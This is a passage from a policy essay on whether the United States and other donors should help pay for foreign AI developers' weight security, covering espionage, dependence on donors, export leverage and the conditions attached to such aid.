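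That centre opened about ten years ago, but official engagement has since broken down. Some contact survived through unofficial channels. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work between Stanford University and Chinese specialists from 2014 to 2020 on threats such as nuclear terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, helped bring experts from both countries back to the centre for talks in July 2026.

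The comparison with PALs has one serious weakness. A lock on a Soviet warhead mainly stopped Soviet soldiers and thieves from using it, and did little to stop American spies from learning about the Soviet arsenal. Better security for a Chinese developer's weights would make American espionage harder as well.

### Would the United States help a Chinese developer?

Washington is very unlikely to give a Chinese developer money or equipment. After the distillation accusations of September 2026, a grant to any of the six accused firms would help protect a model that the US government believes the firm partly copied from American companies. The espionage accusations of the 1990s ended US-Chinese cooperation on guarding nuclear material, which was a less valuable commercial secret than model weights.

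The accusation slightly strengthens the security argument. If a Chinese model has abilities taken from Claude or GPT, a criminal group that steals it gets those abilities too. But Chinese developers usually publish their weights, so criminals don't need to steal them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its full weights for 27 July at the latest, so guarding them after the announcement would have protected them for at most 11 days. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper cite a figure of 41 percent for Chinese models' share of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models.

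The United States would gain a serious interest in Chinese developers' security if those developers kept their most dangerous models closed. They might do so for commercial reasons, or because the two governments agreed on a limit. After the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, American media reported that the agenda had included the misuse of open-source tools by terrorists and criminals. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical experts to develop common standards for high-risk open models. They think this could work despite the mistrust, because researchers anywhere can download an open model and check it.

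If such a group agreed that nobody should publish a model above a certain level of hacking or biological ability, both countries would have weights that needed guarding. The agreement would achieve little if a gang could steal a model that a Chinese developer had promised not to release. The United States could then share the ideas behind its security measures but not the engineering, as it did with the Soviet Union. Much of that is already public, including RAND's benchmarks, which Chinese security teams can read. A further step would be a training centre like the one near Beijing, with a mock data centre and no access to either side's real ones.

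Warnings are the most plausible form of direct help. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might be about to attack crowds in Moscow, although the two countries were nearly open enemies. An American agency that learned of a criminal plot to steal a dangerous Chinese model could similarly tell Beijing. The warning would free almost no money for other uses, and the agency could leave out how it knew. But it would have to consider whether the Chinese company might discover American spies while looking for the thieves.

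### Leverage and the fear of dependence

Security aid gives the donor leverage because the recipient keeps needing software updates, spare parts and new intelligence. That concern became harder for allies to dismiss after an export order took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A French developer that relied on American security systems to protect its most important machines would have to consider what another order might disable.

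Companies like Mistral and Cohere also have a commercial reason to worry, because they sell independence. In remarks carried by Euronext, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, alluded to the politics of access and stressed the need to "maintain access". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is trying to form an alliance of middle powers that depends less on the United States (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). American security engineers inside Cohere would be awkward for both the company and the Canadian government, which plans to own part of it.

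The United States has plenty of leverage over other countries' AI security without paying for it. South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia chips, so Washington could ask for good security as a condition of the export. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An American threat to withhold chips would therefore be hard to get around.

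The June order alarmed people in Europe, and Mistral is now selling to customers who fear another. A donor that keeps using this power to threaten its allies gives them a reason to build the national champions it didn't want to subsidise. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. For security aid, a credible guarantee would mean that the recipient owns the equipment outright, holds the only keys and can keep running the system if the donor withdraws.

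A donor that guarantees not to disable a company's defences in a dispute gives up less than it seems to, because disabling them would risk the theft it had paid to prevent.

### Conditions on the recipient

A donor can try to limit how its help spreads. The umbrella agreement with Russia required American consent before Russia passed equipment to others, and a developer could agree to the same rule for donated hardware. Serial numbers and occasional inspections would catch most illegal resales. Knowledge is much harder to control, because an engineer who has learned how to stop a state attacker can take a job at another company. The donor should assume that anything it teaches will spread, and should leave its most valuable secrets out of the training.

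Limits on where the weights may go would conflict with some recipients' business models. Mistral and Cohere both offer models that customers can run on their own machines, and every copy gives thieves another target. A donor could insist that a particular model stay at approved sites, but the company would lose sales and would probably want compensation. The rule makes sense only for a model so dangerous that the company shouldn't distribute copies anyway. For such a model, the donor could also require the company to repay the funding if it published the weights within an agreed period.

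A protected company could change owners. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha that both governments backed. The combined company will have its headquarters in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*). A donor that had paid for Aleph Alpha's security because it trusted Germany would then be dealing with a Canadian company. This change is harmless, but the buyer could have come from a less friendly country.

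Repayment alone is a weak deterrent to a sale. Cohere's reported valuation is US$20 billion, so repaying a $50 million grant would add only 0.25% to a buyer's price. The buyer would also keep the trained staff and the knowledge of how the defences work. The donor would do better to reserve the right to remove sensitive equipment before a sale, and to ask the host government to review the buyer. Canada has asked Cohere to stay incorporated and headquartered in the country, but a host can impose such a rule more easily than a foreign donor.

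Paying in stages gives the donor more control than a repayment clause, since withholding the next instalment is easier than recovering the last one. Canada will invest in Cohere in stages and receive regular reports on its progress. A security donor could pay for each stage after an outside test, although it would have to rely on a neutral assessor's findings if the company refused to let foreign officials in.

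Aid can also exclude anything useful for training. RAND warns that many AI safety techniques can also help developers improve their models. A test of whether a model can hack may help a developer teach it to hack, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Most measures for protecting weights carry less of this risk. Guards, background checks and limits on how fast data can leave the building don't make a model more capable, and they may slow researchers down.

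Hardware needs more care, because an isolated data centre full of advanced chips protects a model and can also train the next one. For each item, the donor can ask whether the company would want it even if nobody ever tried to steal from it. The company would still want the chips, so the donor should not fund them. It would have no use for an alarm on the server cage, so the donor can help fund that. A company could still accept free alarms and spend the money it had budgeted for them on chips, so the donor should pay only a share of the bill.
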